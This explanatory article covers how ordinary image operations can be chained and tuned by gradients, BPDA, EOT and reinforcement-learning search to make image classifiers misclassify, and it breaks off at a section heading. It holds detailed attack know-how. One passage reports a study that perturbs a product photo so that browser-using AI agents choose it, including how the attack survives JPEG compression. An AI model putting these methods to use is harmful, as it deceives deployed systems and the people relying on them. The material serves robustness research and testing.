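# Optimising adversarial image-processing pipelines with reinforcement learning when the transformations are non-differentiable

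## Fooling a classifier with ordinary image operations

An adversarial image-processing pipeline is a series of ordinary image operations, such as blur, noise, compression and brightness changes, with settings that make an image classifier give a wrong answer. An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that scores an image against each class on a fixed list; the class with the highest score is its prediction. An adversarial example is an image altered so that the prediction changes but a person still recognises what it shows. In 2013, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025), two research groups independently found an effective way to make such images. They used gradients, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each pixel, to work out a faint pattern to add to the image.

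A pipeline attack uses only operations that cameras, phones and websites apply to pictures every day. The attacker searches for which operations to apply, in what order, how strongly and where. Some of these choices give no usable gradient, so researchers search by trial and error, using reinforcement learning, evolutionary search (which keeps and mutates the best of a population of settings) or particle swarms (in which many candidate settings move towards the best ones found so far).

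### Why testers want such attacks

These distortions occur without any attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) describe their everyday causes in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Gaussian noise appears in low light, defocus blur when the subject is out of focus, and motion blur when the camera moves quickly. Brightness varies with daylight, and JPEG compression leaves artefacts because it discards information. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the test set ImageNet-C by applying 15 such distortions, at five strengths each, to photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of pictures in 1,000 classes.

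ImageNet-C measures average performance. If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct class and $c$ a distortion drawn roughly as often as it occurs in the world, the quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\,P(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big].$$

Adversarial robustness is instead the lowest accuracy that any small added change $\delta$ can cause, $\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$, where $b$ limits the size of the change. A pipeline attack uses the distortions from the average-case test but searches for the worst case, as in the adversarial test. It can therefore find a bad combination of moderate settings that testing one distortion at a time would miss. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, make a similar case for noise, blur and brightness filters, arguing that most attacks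 rely on unnatural distortions, which may not carry over from one application to another. A failure that such a search finds may also occur in use, but it could be very rare because the settings are tuned to one image and one classifier.

Many of these distortions also appear in the training data of newer models. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's in LAION-400M, a large set of images gathered from the web, and recent models' scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off. An attack that fools a network trained only on ImageNet may therefore fail against a model trained on web data. In *SwordBench* (2026), however, strong noise still visibly lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on web images and their captions. Gaussian noise did so from the third of five strengths upwards, and shot noise, the grain that comes from light arriving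 in discrete packets, did so from the fourth. The effect of blur depends more on the model. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises an evaluation of 84 CLIP models in which the image encoder's architecture strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

Real attackers also use these operations. NIST describes a case study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without running any optimisation.

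### Access, queries and success

The target classifier is the model that the attacker wants to make wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a class the attacker chose beforehand.

A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients. NIST defines the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. If the target returns scores, the attacker can tell whether a slightly wider blur has brought the classifier closer to a mistake, but if it returns only a label, the output doesn't change until the prediction does.

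A query is one image submitted to the classifier, together with the answer it returns. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, point out that each query to a classifier behind a web interface typically costs money, so black-box attackers try to use few. They allow 10,000 queries per image, a common limit, and count the attack as failed beyond it; Sarkar and colleagues allow 3,500. Both groups exclude failed attacks when they report the average number of queries. An attack that fails on the hard images can therefore have a low average, so the average means little without the success rate.

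The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes the target to misclassify within its budget. Images that the target already gets wrong are excluded because they need no attack. Krone and colleagues attacked a network with 94.98% accuracy on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, so they calculated the success rate over 9,498 images. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, attack classifiers with a single small image filter and instead count every image whose prediction changes, whether or not the original prediction was right.

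### A pipeline of four operations

Take a pipeline that blurs an image, adds noise to it, saves it as a JPEG file and opens it again, and finally shifts its brightness. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, write such a chain as a composition of functions, each with a parameter and an allowed interval for that parameter. With $\theta$ for all the settings together, the processed image is

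$$T_\theta(x) = A_4(A_3(A_2(A_1(x;\theta_1);\theta_2);\theta_3);\theta_4).$$

Here $A_1$ is Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. $A_2$ adds an independent random number to every colour value. $A_3$ is the JPEG step, and $A_4$ adds the same amount to every colour value and clips the results to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (full intensity). Because of the noise, the same $\theta$ gives a slightly different image each time unless the attacker fixes the random numbers.

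| Setting | Type | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Blur: width of the window, in pixels | odd whole number | 1, 3, …, 13 |
| Blur: standard deviation of the weights | continuous | 0.5 to 5 |
| Noise: variance | continuous | 0.0001 to about 0.0004 |
| JPEG quality | whole number | 10 to 100 |
| Brightness shift | continuous | within −1 to 1 |
| Order of the operations | choice | 24 orders |
| Kind: which operations to include | choice | any of the four |

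The ranges for blur, noise and compression come from *Take Fake as Real* (2024), in which Xie, Ye and colleagues used such operations to evade detectors of AI-generated images. The brightness range is the widest that Hsiung and colleagues permit; a shift near either end would leave the picture almost black or almost white.

The order of the operations matters because they do not commute. Blurring smooths away noise added before it, but not noise added afterwards. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (2023) calls the ordered list of operations an attack sequence. The order can be fixed throughout the attack or scheduled, which means that it changes as the attack proceeds. Hsiung and colleagues tested scheduling on a different set of operations, including hue shifts and rotations, and found that a learned order raised the success rate over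 a random order by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

The discrete settings alone give 15,288 combinations, from seven blur widths, 91 JPEG qualities and 24 orders of operations. Trying each combination once on a single image, with the continuous settings fixed, would exceed a limit of 10,000 queries. Choosing where to distort the image adds more options. Sarkar and colleagues distort only some of the image's two-by-two-pixel squares, and a 224-by-224-pixel image has 12,544 of them.

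### The problem in two forms

The attacker wants the classifier to do badly on the processed image while the image stays close to the original. One way to write this is

$$\max_{\theta}\; L\big(f(T_\theta(x)),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(T_\theta(x),\,x\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse, $d$ is a measure of distance between two images and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, with $p_y$ the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For an untargeted attack Krone and colleagues prefer a margin: the log-probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. The margin has the convenience that it turns positive exactly when the prediction flips, whereas a high cross-entropy does not by itself guarantee an error.

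Some attacks do not limit the distance between the original and altered images. Hsiung and colleagues limit only the settings of the operations, such as how far the hue may rotate. Warnecke and Rieck start instead from the problem of finding the smallest change that alters the prediction.

The other common form merges both aims into one number:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta) = L\big(f(T_\theta(x)),\,y\big) - \lambda\, d\big(T_\theta(x),\,x\big).$$

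The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of visible change. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the untouched image. A mild setting lowers this to 0.3 at a distance of 0.2, and a harsh one lowers it to 0.2 at a distance of 0.5. The cross-entropy rises by 1.10 in the mild case and by 1.50 in the harsh case. With $\lambda = 2$, the mild setting scores higher, at 0.70 against 0.50. With $\lambda = 1$, the harsh setting scores higher, at 1.00 against 0.90. A hard limit of $\varepsilon = 0.3$ would rule out the harsh setting regardless of its score. The weighted form suits search methods that need a single score for each attempt, but someone has to choose $\lambda$, and that choice partly determines how visible the resulting attacks are. Warnecke and Rieck use a variant that penalises the size of the filter's weights instead of the difference between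 the images.

### Measures of distance

Write $x_i$ and $x'_i$ for the colour values of the original and the processed image.

- The L0 distance is the number of changed pixels. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolbox for robustness tests, counts changed values instead, so that one colour pixel can count three times.
- The L2 distance is the root of the summed squared changes, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$.
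- The L∞ distance is the largest single change, $\max_i |x_i - x'_i|$.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. As it measures similarity, an attacker keeps it above a limit, or uses $1-\text{SSIM}$ as the distance.
- LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, is the distance between the features that a neural network computes from the two images, and it equals 0 when they are identical.

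The choice of distance metric matters a lot for whole-image operations. A brightness shift of 0.05 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has an L∞ distance of 0.05, which is exactly the limit that Krone and colleagues set on ImageNet. But because the shift changes every pixel, its L2 distance is about 19.4 if no value hits the ends of the range, nearly four times the limit of 5 that Sarkar and colleagues give as the usual one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), whose attacks cover L0, L2 and L∞, warns that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly.

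### The pipeline as a task for an agent

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward. These methods model the task formally as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward.

For the four-operation pipeline, the state could be the image as processed so far, together with the target classifier's scores for it. An action is the next operation with its settings, such as JPEG compression at quality 40. The reward is the resulting change in $J$, which is the rise in loss minus $\lambda$ times the rise in distance. An episode is one run through the pipeline, here four steps. The rewards over an episode sum to the final value of $J$ minus its starting value, because the intermediate values cancel. An agent that maximises its total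 reward therefore solves the weighted problem above, but the match is exact only if later rewards count as much as early ones. Sarkar and colleagues discount each further step by a factor of 0.95, and they divide the gain in misclassification by the added L2 distance, whereas $J$ subtracts the distance term. Their agent therefore optimises a related but different objective.

The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action. It is usually a probability distribution $\pi_\phi(a \mid s)$ over actions $a$ in state $s$, with learned parameters $\phi$. For the brightness shift, it might be a normal distribution with a learned mean and spread. For JPEG quality or the kind of operation, it might be a list of probabilities that sum to one. The agent tries nearly everything early in training, and the distribution later narrows around actions that have earned high rewards.

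An agent can also choose all the settings at once, in a single-step episode. Krone and colleagues set up their attack this way, although their agent chooses pixel changes instead of filter settings. In their attack, the state is always the original image and each action is a complete perturbation. In either arrangement, a policy-gradient method adjusts $\phi$ using sampled rewards, so it needs the derivative of the policy but not of the blur, the JPEG step or the target classifier.

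## Where gradients fail in a processing pipeline

A white-box attacker can differentiate the classifier. If every operation in the pipeline has a useful derivative too, the attacker can tune the settings by following the gradient and has little need for trial and error. The chain rule connects the pieces. Write $x_0$ for the original image, $x_k = A_k(x_{k-1};\theta_k)$ for the image after operation $k$, and $J_k$ for the matrix of derivatives of $x_k$ with respect to $x_{k-1}$. For the pipeline of blur, noise, JPEG and brightness shift, the gradient of the loss with respect to the blur settings is

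$$\nabla_{\theta_1} L = \Big(\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \theta_1}\Big)^{\!\top} J_2^{\top} J_3^{\top} J_4^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_4} L .$$

Software computes this product from right to left. It starts with the gradient at the classifier's input and multiplies it by the derivatives of the brightness shift, JPEG and the noise step in turn, then by the derivative of the blurred image with respect to the blur settings. The attacker moves the settings a small step in the direction that raises the loss, reruns the pipeline and repeats the process.

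An attacker can also change the pixels before the image enters the pipeline, in which case the leftmost factor is $J_1^\top$. Most research on repairing gradients concerns pixel changes, because defenders have often put JPEG compression or a similar operation in front of a classifier to remove adversarial patterns. The standard pixel attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every colour value by a small fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clips the total change to the permitted limit.

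One factor of zeros makes the whole product zero. If $J_3$ is zero, the blur and noise settings have no gradient, but the brightness shift, which comes after JPEG, still has one. Four kinds of obstacle can stop a gradient or spoil it:

- a derivative that is zero almost everywhere, as with rounding;
- a choice between separate options, such as the kind of filter, where no small step exists;
- randomness, which changes the gradient from one run to the next;
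- code or a model that the attacker cannot see and therefore cannot differentiate.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) classifies the failures differently. It calls gradients "shattered" when they are missing or wrong, "stochastic" when they depend on random numbers, and "vanishing" or "exploding" when a very long computation makes them too small or too large to use. It omits hidden code because it assumes the attacker knows both the classifier and the defence.

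### Filters that have ordinary derivatives

Several of the most common image filters are differentiable, though people often call filters non-differentiable as a class. Gaussian blur is linear, so the derivative of an output pixel with respect to a neighbouring input pixel is that neighbour's weight. The weights vary smoothly with the standard deviation, so an attacker can also use gradients to tune the strength of the blur.

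Additive noise is differentiable with respect to its variance $v$ once the attacker fixes the random numbers $z$. The noisy image is then $x + \sqrt{v}\,z$, and its derivative is $z/(2\sqrt{v})$. A brightness shift has a derivative of 1 for colour values that stay within range and 0 for those clipped to the minimum or maximum.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in its window. If the window holds 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the output is 0.5. Raising the 0.5 pixel to 0.51 raises the output to 0.51, while a small change to either of the others has no effect. The derivative is therefore 1 for one pixel and 0 for the rest, and is undefined only where values tie for the middle place. Such ties are common in flat areas of real photographs, but differentiation software handles them by picking one of the tied pixels.

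A filter can have a derivative that misses most of what the filter does. *Improving Robustness with Image Filtering* (Terzi, Carletti and Susto, 2021) describes a filter that merges neighbouring patches when an adjusted colour distance between them falls below a threshold, then gives each merged patch its average colour. As long as the patches stay the same, each output pixel has a derivative with respect to the input pixels in its patch, but this derivative doesn't capture the larger change that occurs when two patches merge.

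### Rounding in JPEG and bit-depth reduction

JPEG loses its gradient at one kind of operation, rounding. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) describes how the encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and may shrink the colour channels by averaging two-by-two blocks. The encoder then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites each eight-by-eight block as a sum of wave patterns, with a coefficient for the amount of each. All of these steps have derivatives, because the colour conversion and the DCT are matrix multiplications and averaging is also linear.

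The encoder next divides each coefficient $c$ by a step size $q$ and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by $q$ again, which gives

$$\hat c = q \cdot \operatorname{round}(c/q).$$

With a quantisation step of 16, the coefficients 37 and 39 both become 32, because 37/16 ≈ 2.31 and 39/16 ≈ 2.44 both round to 2. The coefficient 41 becomes 48, because 41/16 ≈ 2.56 rounds to 3. The output is 32 for every coefficient between 24 and 40, so its derivative there is zero. At 40 the output jumps by 16 and has no derivative.

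Bit-depth reduction also rounds values, but it acts directly on the pixels, for example by reducing 256 levels per colour to 8. Standard JPEG software accepts whole-number quality settings and computes whole-number step sizes from them, so the attacker can't make an arbitrarily small change to the quality and measure its effect.

*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a paper on protecting personal photographs from deepfake generators, confirms that the gradient through standard JPEG is exactly zero at every pixel at qualities of 50, 75 and 90. Keeping the same rounding but treating its derivative as 1 gave every pixel a non-zero gradient. This gives the attacker a direction to follow, but only attack results can show whether that direction is useful.

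### Replacing the derivative and keeping the operation

The usual repair for rounding is backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attacker keeps the real operation $g$ when computing the classifier's output and substitutes a smoother function only when computing derivatives. In the simplest version the substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

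1. Run the current image $\hat x$ through the real operation and the classifier, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the processed image $g(\hat x)$.
3. Use that gradient as if it were the gradient with respect to $\hat x$.
4. Take a small step, run the real operation again and repeat.

As a formula, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

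The quantisation example shows why a wrong derivative can help. Suppose a larger output coefficient would raise the loss, and the current coefficient is 37. The true derivative is zero, so ordinary gradient ascent leaves it unchanged. BPDA pushes the coefficient to 38, then to 39, with no change in the output, until it passes 40 and the output jumps to 48. Because the individual steps are inexact, BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with true gradients, as Athalye and colleagues found. They also found that the real operation has to stay in the forward pass. Using the substitute in both passes failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

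The identity works as a substitute only if the operation leaves the image nearly unchanged, which *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) identifies as the attack's key assumption. If an operation inverted the image by replacing each value $x$ with $1-x$, its derivative would be −1, but the identity would supply +1, so the attack would move in the wrong direction. BPDA in general is less restrictive, since the attacker can pick any differentiable function that resembles the operation.

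Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), replacing each sharp switch from 0 to 1 with a ramp on the backward pass. An earlier attack designed for this encoding had left a CIFAR-10 classifier with 50% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.031, and BPDA lowered that to 0%.

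Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2019), in *A blessing in disguise*, designed CAPTCHAs, the character puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, to defeat a text-recognition program even after it had cleaned up the images. The clean-up applied a differentiable Gaussian filter and then binarisation, a non-differentiable operation that turns every pixel black or white. They differentiated the filter directly and replaced binarisation with a steep S-shaped curve on the backward pass. The program read 68.4% of the easy puzzles when the attack didn't include the clean-up and none when it did. On the hard puzzles, including the clean-up reduced the program's accuracy from 45% to 4%. People read 94% of the easy puzzles in both cases. The comparison adds or removes both operations together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the S-shaped curve.

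The evidence is stronger for defences that transform the input image. Athalye and colleagues attacked a set of these defences on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, replacing JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction with the identity function when computing gradients. The best defence had kept accuracy above 60% in its designers' tests, but the new attacks reduced it to 0%, and every image was assigned to a class chosen at random beforehand. Seven of the nine defences in their case study relied on broken gradients, and they defeated six of these completely. BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, which redraws each image with a generative network before classifying it.

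BPDA is easy to apply, and the toolbox *advertorch v0.1* (2019) includes a wrapper for it. However, it is a poor choice when the true derivative is available. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), PGD with the full gradient always did better than PGD with BPDA, although that test used only two images.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a gradient attack has gone wrong. One is that an attack using only outputs beats one using gradients, which shouldn't happen because a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. Another is that random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses within the same limit. If a reinforcement-learning attack outperforms PGD under identical limits, the first thing to check is whether PGD had a working gradient.

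### Differentiable versions of JPEG

A substitute that follows JPEG more closely than the identity should give better directions. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) lists several replacements for rounding that researchers have tried, including random noise as wide as one quantisation step and a third-order polynomial. In its usual form the polynomial replaces $\operatorname{round}(u)$ with $\operatorname{round}(u) + (u - \operatorname{round}(u))^3$. For the three coefficients from the earlier example, with a step of 16, the results are:

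| Coefficient | JPEG output | True derivative | Identity derivative | Polynomial output | Polynomial derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 32.5 | 0.29 |
| 39 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 33.3 | 0.57 |
| 41 | 48 | 0 | 1 | 46.7 | 0.57 |

The polynomial's derivative grows as the coefficient approaches the jump at 40, so the attack concentrates on coefficients that are close to rounding to a different value. The derivative is zero at exact multiples of the step, where the identity would still pass a gradient.

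Rounding the coefficients is only one of JPEG's discontinuities. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier approximations and built a new one that has derivatives with respect to the image, the quality setting, the table of step sizes and the colour conversion. According to its project page, the earlier approximations left out the rounding down of the step sizes and the clipping of the table and the final image. The new one adds smooth substitutes for all of these. Its straight-through variant uses exact rounding on the forward pass and a substitute derivative on the backward pass.

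The omissions matter most under strong compression. *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models* (Reich et al., 2023) compares an older approximation of JPEG with the new one on a sample picture. It measures how close each is to real JPEG using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which a 10-decibel increase means a tenfold smaller mean squared error. At quality 50, the two scored almost the same, at 43.13 and 43.25 decibels. At quality 1, the older one scored 18.05 and the new one 36.39. Across all its tests, the paper reports an average gain of 3.47 decibels over the best previous version.

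The derivative with respect to JPEG quality lets a pipeline attacker adjust the quality by gradient ascent, even though the options are 91 whole numbers. The attacker still has to round the final quality to a whole number and check that the attack works with real JPEG.

The results of that check can be disappointing. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) used Reich and colleagues' approximation, set to quality 75, in a gradient attack. They targeted computer-use agents, which operate a web browser from screenshots, rather than image classifiers. They altered one product photograph by at most 8/255 per colour value so that an agent asked to shop would choose that product from five. An agent choosing at random would pick it 20% of the time. They then compressed the finished images with real JPEG at quality 75. The figures are success rates in per cent.

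| Model | No compression | JPEG, ignored by the attack | JPEG, included in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 93.3 | 21.6 | 53.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.5 | 22.2 | 32.4 |
| Kimi-VL | 97.7 | 19.2 | 34.4 |
| EvoCUA | 75.4 | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| Average | 87.2 | 22.6 | 41.3 |

Seip and Hein conclude that JPEG is not a reliable defence, since the adapted attack recovers "a large part" of the success lost to compression. On average, it recovered 18.7 of the 64.6 percentage points lost, or about 29%. *DRIFT* (2026) contains a similar result for models that control robots from camera images. At quality 50, including JPEG in a PGD attack raised its success rate from 2% to 28.7%, still well below the rate without compression.

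These rates are far below the complete success of the 2018 attacks on ImageNet classifiers, but the tasks differ. The product photograph had to work in any of five positions, next to products that the attacker didn't know in advance. Compression also removes part of any pattern that fits within the limit, and a better gradient cannot restore it. *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* argues that researchers have not tested differentiable JPEG enough, and proposes an attack that adapts the compression level as it runs.

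### Averaging over random transformations

Randomness is an obstacle only when the attacker doesn't control it. For example, a website or a defender may resize each incoming image by a random amount, so a gradient computed for one size can point the wrong way for the next.

The repair is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker maximises the average loss over the distribution $T$ of random transformations $t$, and estimates its gradient from $k$ samples:

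$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y).$$

At each step, the attacker draws new transformations, computes a gradient through each one and averages the gradients. Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples per step were enough against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. If the random operation also lacks a useful derivative, the attacker can use BPDA to approximate each sample's gradient. Athalye and colleagues did this against a defence that rebuilds the picture from patches of other images.

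Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a defence that enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and then pads it at random. The defence's designers had attacked it with a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and accuracy had stayed at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues drew new sizes and positions throughout the attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at an L∞ limit of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

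The gradient worked in that experiment, even though the possible sizes were whole numbers, because the attacker was changing the pixels and did not choose the size. Discrete operations block the gradient when the attacker has to choose among them. For example, if the attacker tunes the probability of picking blur over noise, the distribution $T$ depends on that probability, and the formula above no longer gives the gradient with respect to it. Policy-gradient methods handle this case.

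### A learned stand-in for hidden processing

EOT and BPDA both assume that the attacker knows roughly what the operation does. Camera makers seldom disclose how their image signal processor, the chip that turns raw sensor readings into a colour picture, does its work. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, attacked classifiers behind such processors by training a neural network to imitate the chip:

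1. They fed raw images to the real processor and recorded the colour pictures that came out.
2. They trained a U-Net, a network that maps one image to another, to reproduce those pictures with the smallest absolute error.
3. They ran PGD through this network and the classifier to make perturbed versions of the images they wanted to attack, at randomly chosen strengths.
4. They passed the perturbed versions through the real processor and continued training the network on the new pairs.
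5. They ran the final attack through the retrained network and tested it on the real processor.

The retraining in steps 3 and 4 was essential. The network from step 2 produced pictures that looked like the processor's, but attacks using the network's gradients often failed on the real chip. Two functions can have nearly equal values but very different slopes. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its derivative by up to 1. Training on perturbed images made the network more accurate for the small changes that the attack would use.

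Phan and colleagues report a 92% fooling rate for attacks that target one image processor and try to leave the same classifier's answers unchanged when images pass through other processors. They needed many outputs from the real processor and full access to the classifier, so the experiment covers the case where the processor's workings are hidden but the classifier is known.

*Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) applies the same idea to the unknown processing that social networks apply to uploaded pictures. Its stand-in contains a differentiable JPEG layer with a quality setting estimated from data. An attacker with no estimate of the quality can use a cruder method. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) describes perturbations with less fine detail, which leave JPEG less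 to discard at any quality setting.

An attacker can also train a stand-in for a hidden classifier and hope that images that fool the stand-in will fool the original. Phan and colleagues note that adversarial patterns often transfer poorly between networks, and the attacker can't know whether a given pattern has transferred without querying the original.

### What remains for search

For a white-box attacker, then, neither rounding nor randomness is a good reason to abandon gradients. Whether discrete choices are a good reason depends on how many there are. The example pipeline has seven blur widths, but the attacker can cover much the same range by keeping the widest window and varying the standard deviation continuously. Differentiable JPEG lets the attacker optimise the quality setting with gradients too. The remaining choices are which operations to use and in what order. Four operations,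 each used at most once, make only 64 ordered lists, so the attacker could run a separate gradient attack for each list and keep the best result.

Ten operations can form about 9.9 million ordered lists without repeats, too many to optimise each one separately. The attacker can instead replace each choice of operation with a weighted mixture of all the operations' outputs and tune the weights by gradient. But an equal blend of a blurred image and a compressed one is an image that neither operation would produce, so the best mixture may become a bad pipeline once the attacker settles on one operation per step. Searching over the actual lists avoids this problem, and the attacker can still use gradients to set the operations' strengths within each list.

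A hidden classifier is the more serious obstacle because the attacker can't compute $\nabla_{x_4}L$, the rightmost factor in the chain rule, and the gradient for every setting depends on it. Unless attacks developed on a copy of the classifier transfer well, the attacker has to learn from queries, either by estimating the gradient numerically or by searching directly. Sarkar and colleagues face both difficulties, since their black-box agent must also choose where to distort the image. There are more than $10^{34}$ ways to choose just ten of the 12,544 squares.

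## How search finds a direction without gradients

When the classifier is hidden, the attacker gets only a score $J(\theta)$ from each attempt with settings $\theta$. The score is the classifier's loss minus a penalty for visible change. The attacker can compare two scores to see which settings were better, but not where to look next. Policy-gradient methods find a direction by drawing settings at random from a probability distribution, then shifting the distribution so that high-scoring settings become more likely.

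### The policy-gradient estimator

Write $\pi_\phi(\theta)$ for the probability that a policy with learned parameters $\phi$ picks the settings $\theta$. Its average score is

$$\bar J(\phi) = \sum_{\theta} \pi_\phi(\theta)\, J(\theta),$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous settings. This average is smooth in $\phi$ even if the pipeline contains rounding, hidden code or a choice of filters, because $J(\theta)$ is just a fixed number attached to each $\theta$. For example, if a policy picks JPEG quality 40 with probability $p$ and quality 90 otherwise, its average score is $p\,J(40) + (1-p)\,J(90)$. This is a straight line in $p$, however differently the two qualities treat the image.

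Differentiating the average therefore means differentiating only the probabilities. Since $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi = \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi / \pi_\phi$,

$$\nabla_\phi \bar J = \sum_\theta J(\theta)\,\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(\theta) = \sum_\theta \pi_\phi(\theta)\, J(\theta)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\phi}\big[J(\theta)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(\theta)\big].$$

The last form is an average over the policy's own draws, so the attacker can estimate it from samples:

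1. Draw $N$ groups of settings from the policy.
2. Run the pipeline with each group, query the classifier and compute the score.
3. Multiply each score by the gradient of the log-probability of the settings that earned it, and average the $N$ products.
4. Move $\phi$ a small step in the direction of the average, then repeat.

Ronald Williams introduced this method to reinforcement learning in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Several groups had already derived the estimator in the 1960s, one of them for designing nuclear reactors, according to the survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019). The estimator works in both discrete and continuous settings. Its main drawback is still high variance, according to *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026).

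The estimator is correct on average only if the range of possible settings doesn't depend on $\phi$. The 2019 survey shows how it fails for a uniform distribution whose upper end is the learned parameter. Suppose an attacker draws the blur strength uniformly between 0 and $\phi$, and the score $J$ equals the strength. The average score is $\phi/2$, so the true gradient is $+1/2$, but the estimator averages $-1/2$ and the attacker would reduce the blur. A normal distribution avoids the problem because it has no end points. The attacker can clip any draw outside the allowed range as the first step of the pipeline, leaving the distribution unchanged.

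### Two filters and a baseline

Suppose a policy chooses between filter A, which scores 0.8, and filter B, which scores 0.2. Its only parameter is the logit $\phi$, and it picks A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\phi})$. At $\phi = 0$ it picks each filter with probability 0.5. The average score is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$ and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $\phi$ is $p(1-p)$, so the true gradient is $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$.

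The attacker doesn't know both scores beforehand and has to estimate the gradient from whichever filter comes up.

| Filter drawn | Score | Gradient of log-probability | Estimate | Estimate with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.15 |

The two plain estimates average 0.15, but drawing B moves the policy the wrong way because B's positive score makes B more likely, even though A is better. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score before multiplying corrects this. With $b = 0.5$, B's score counts as worse than expected, and both draws give an estimate of exactly 0.15. A step of that size moves $\phi$ from 0 to 0.15 and the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.537.

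A constant baseline doesn't change the average estimate. Probabilities sum to one, so the gradient of the log-probability averages zero over the policy's draws, and so does any constant times it. But the baseline can raise or lower the variance. When the policy picks A with probability 0.9, a baseline of 0.26 removes all the variance. The average score, a common baseline, is 0.74, and using it nearly doubles the spread of the estimates compared with using no baseline.

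*Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (Li and Chen, 2020) uses the best loss found so far as the baseline. Its policy sets noise on individual pixels, and the sampled loss includes the perceptual distance, which is not differentiated. An attacker can do the same with any computable measure of visible change.

### Natural evolution strategies

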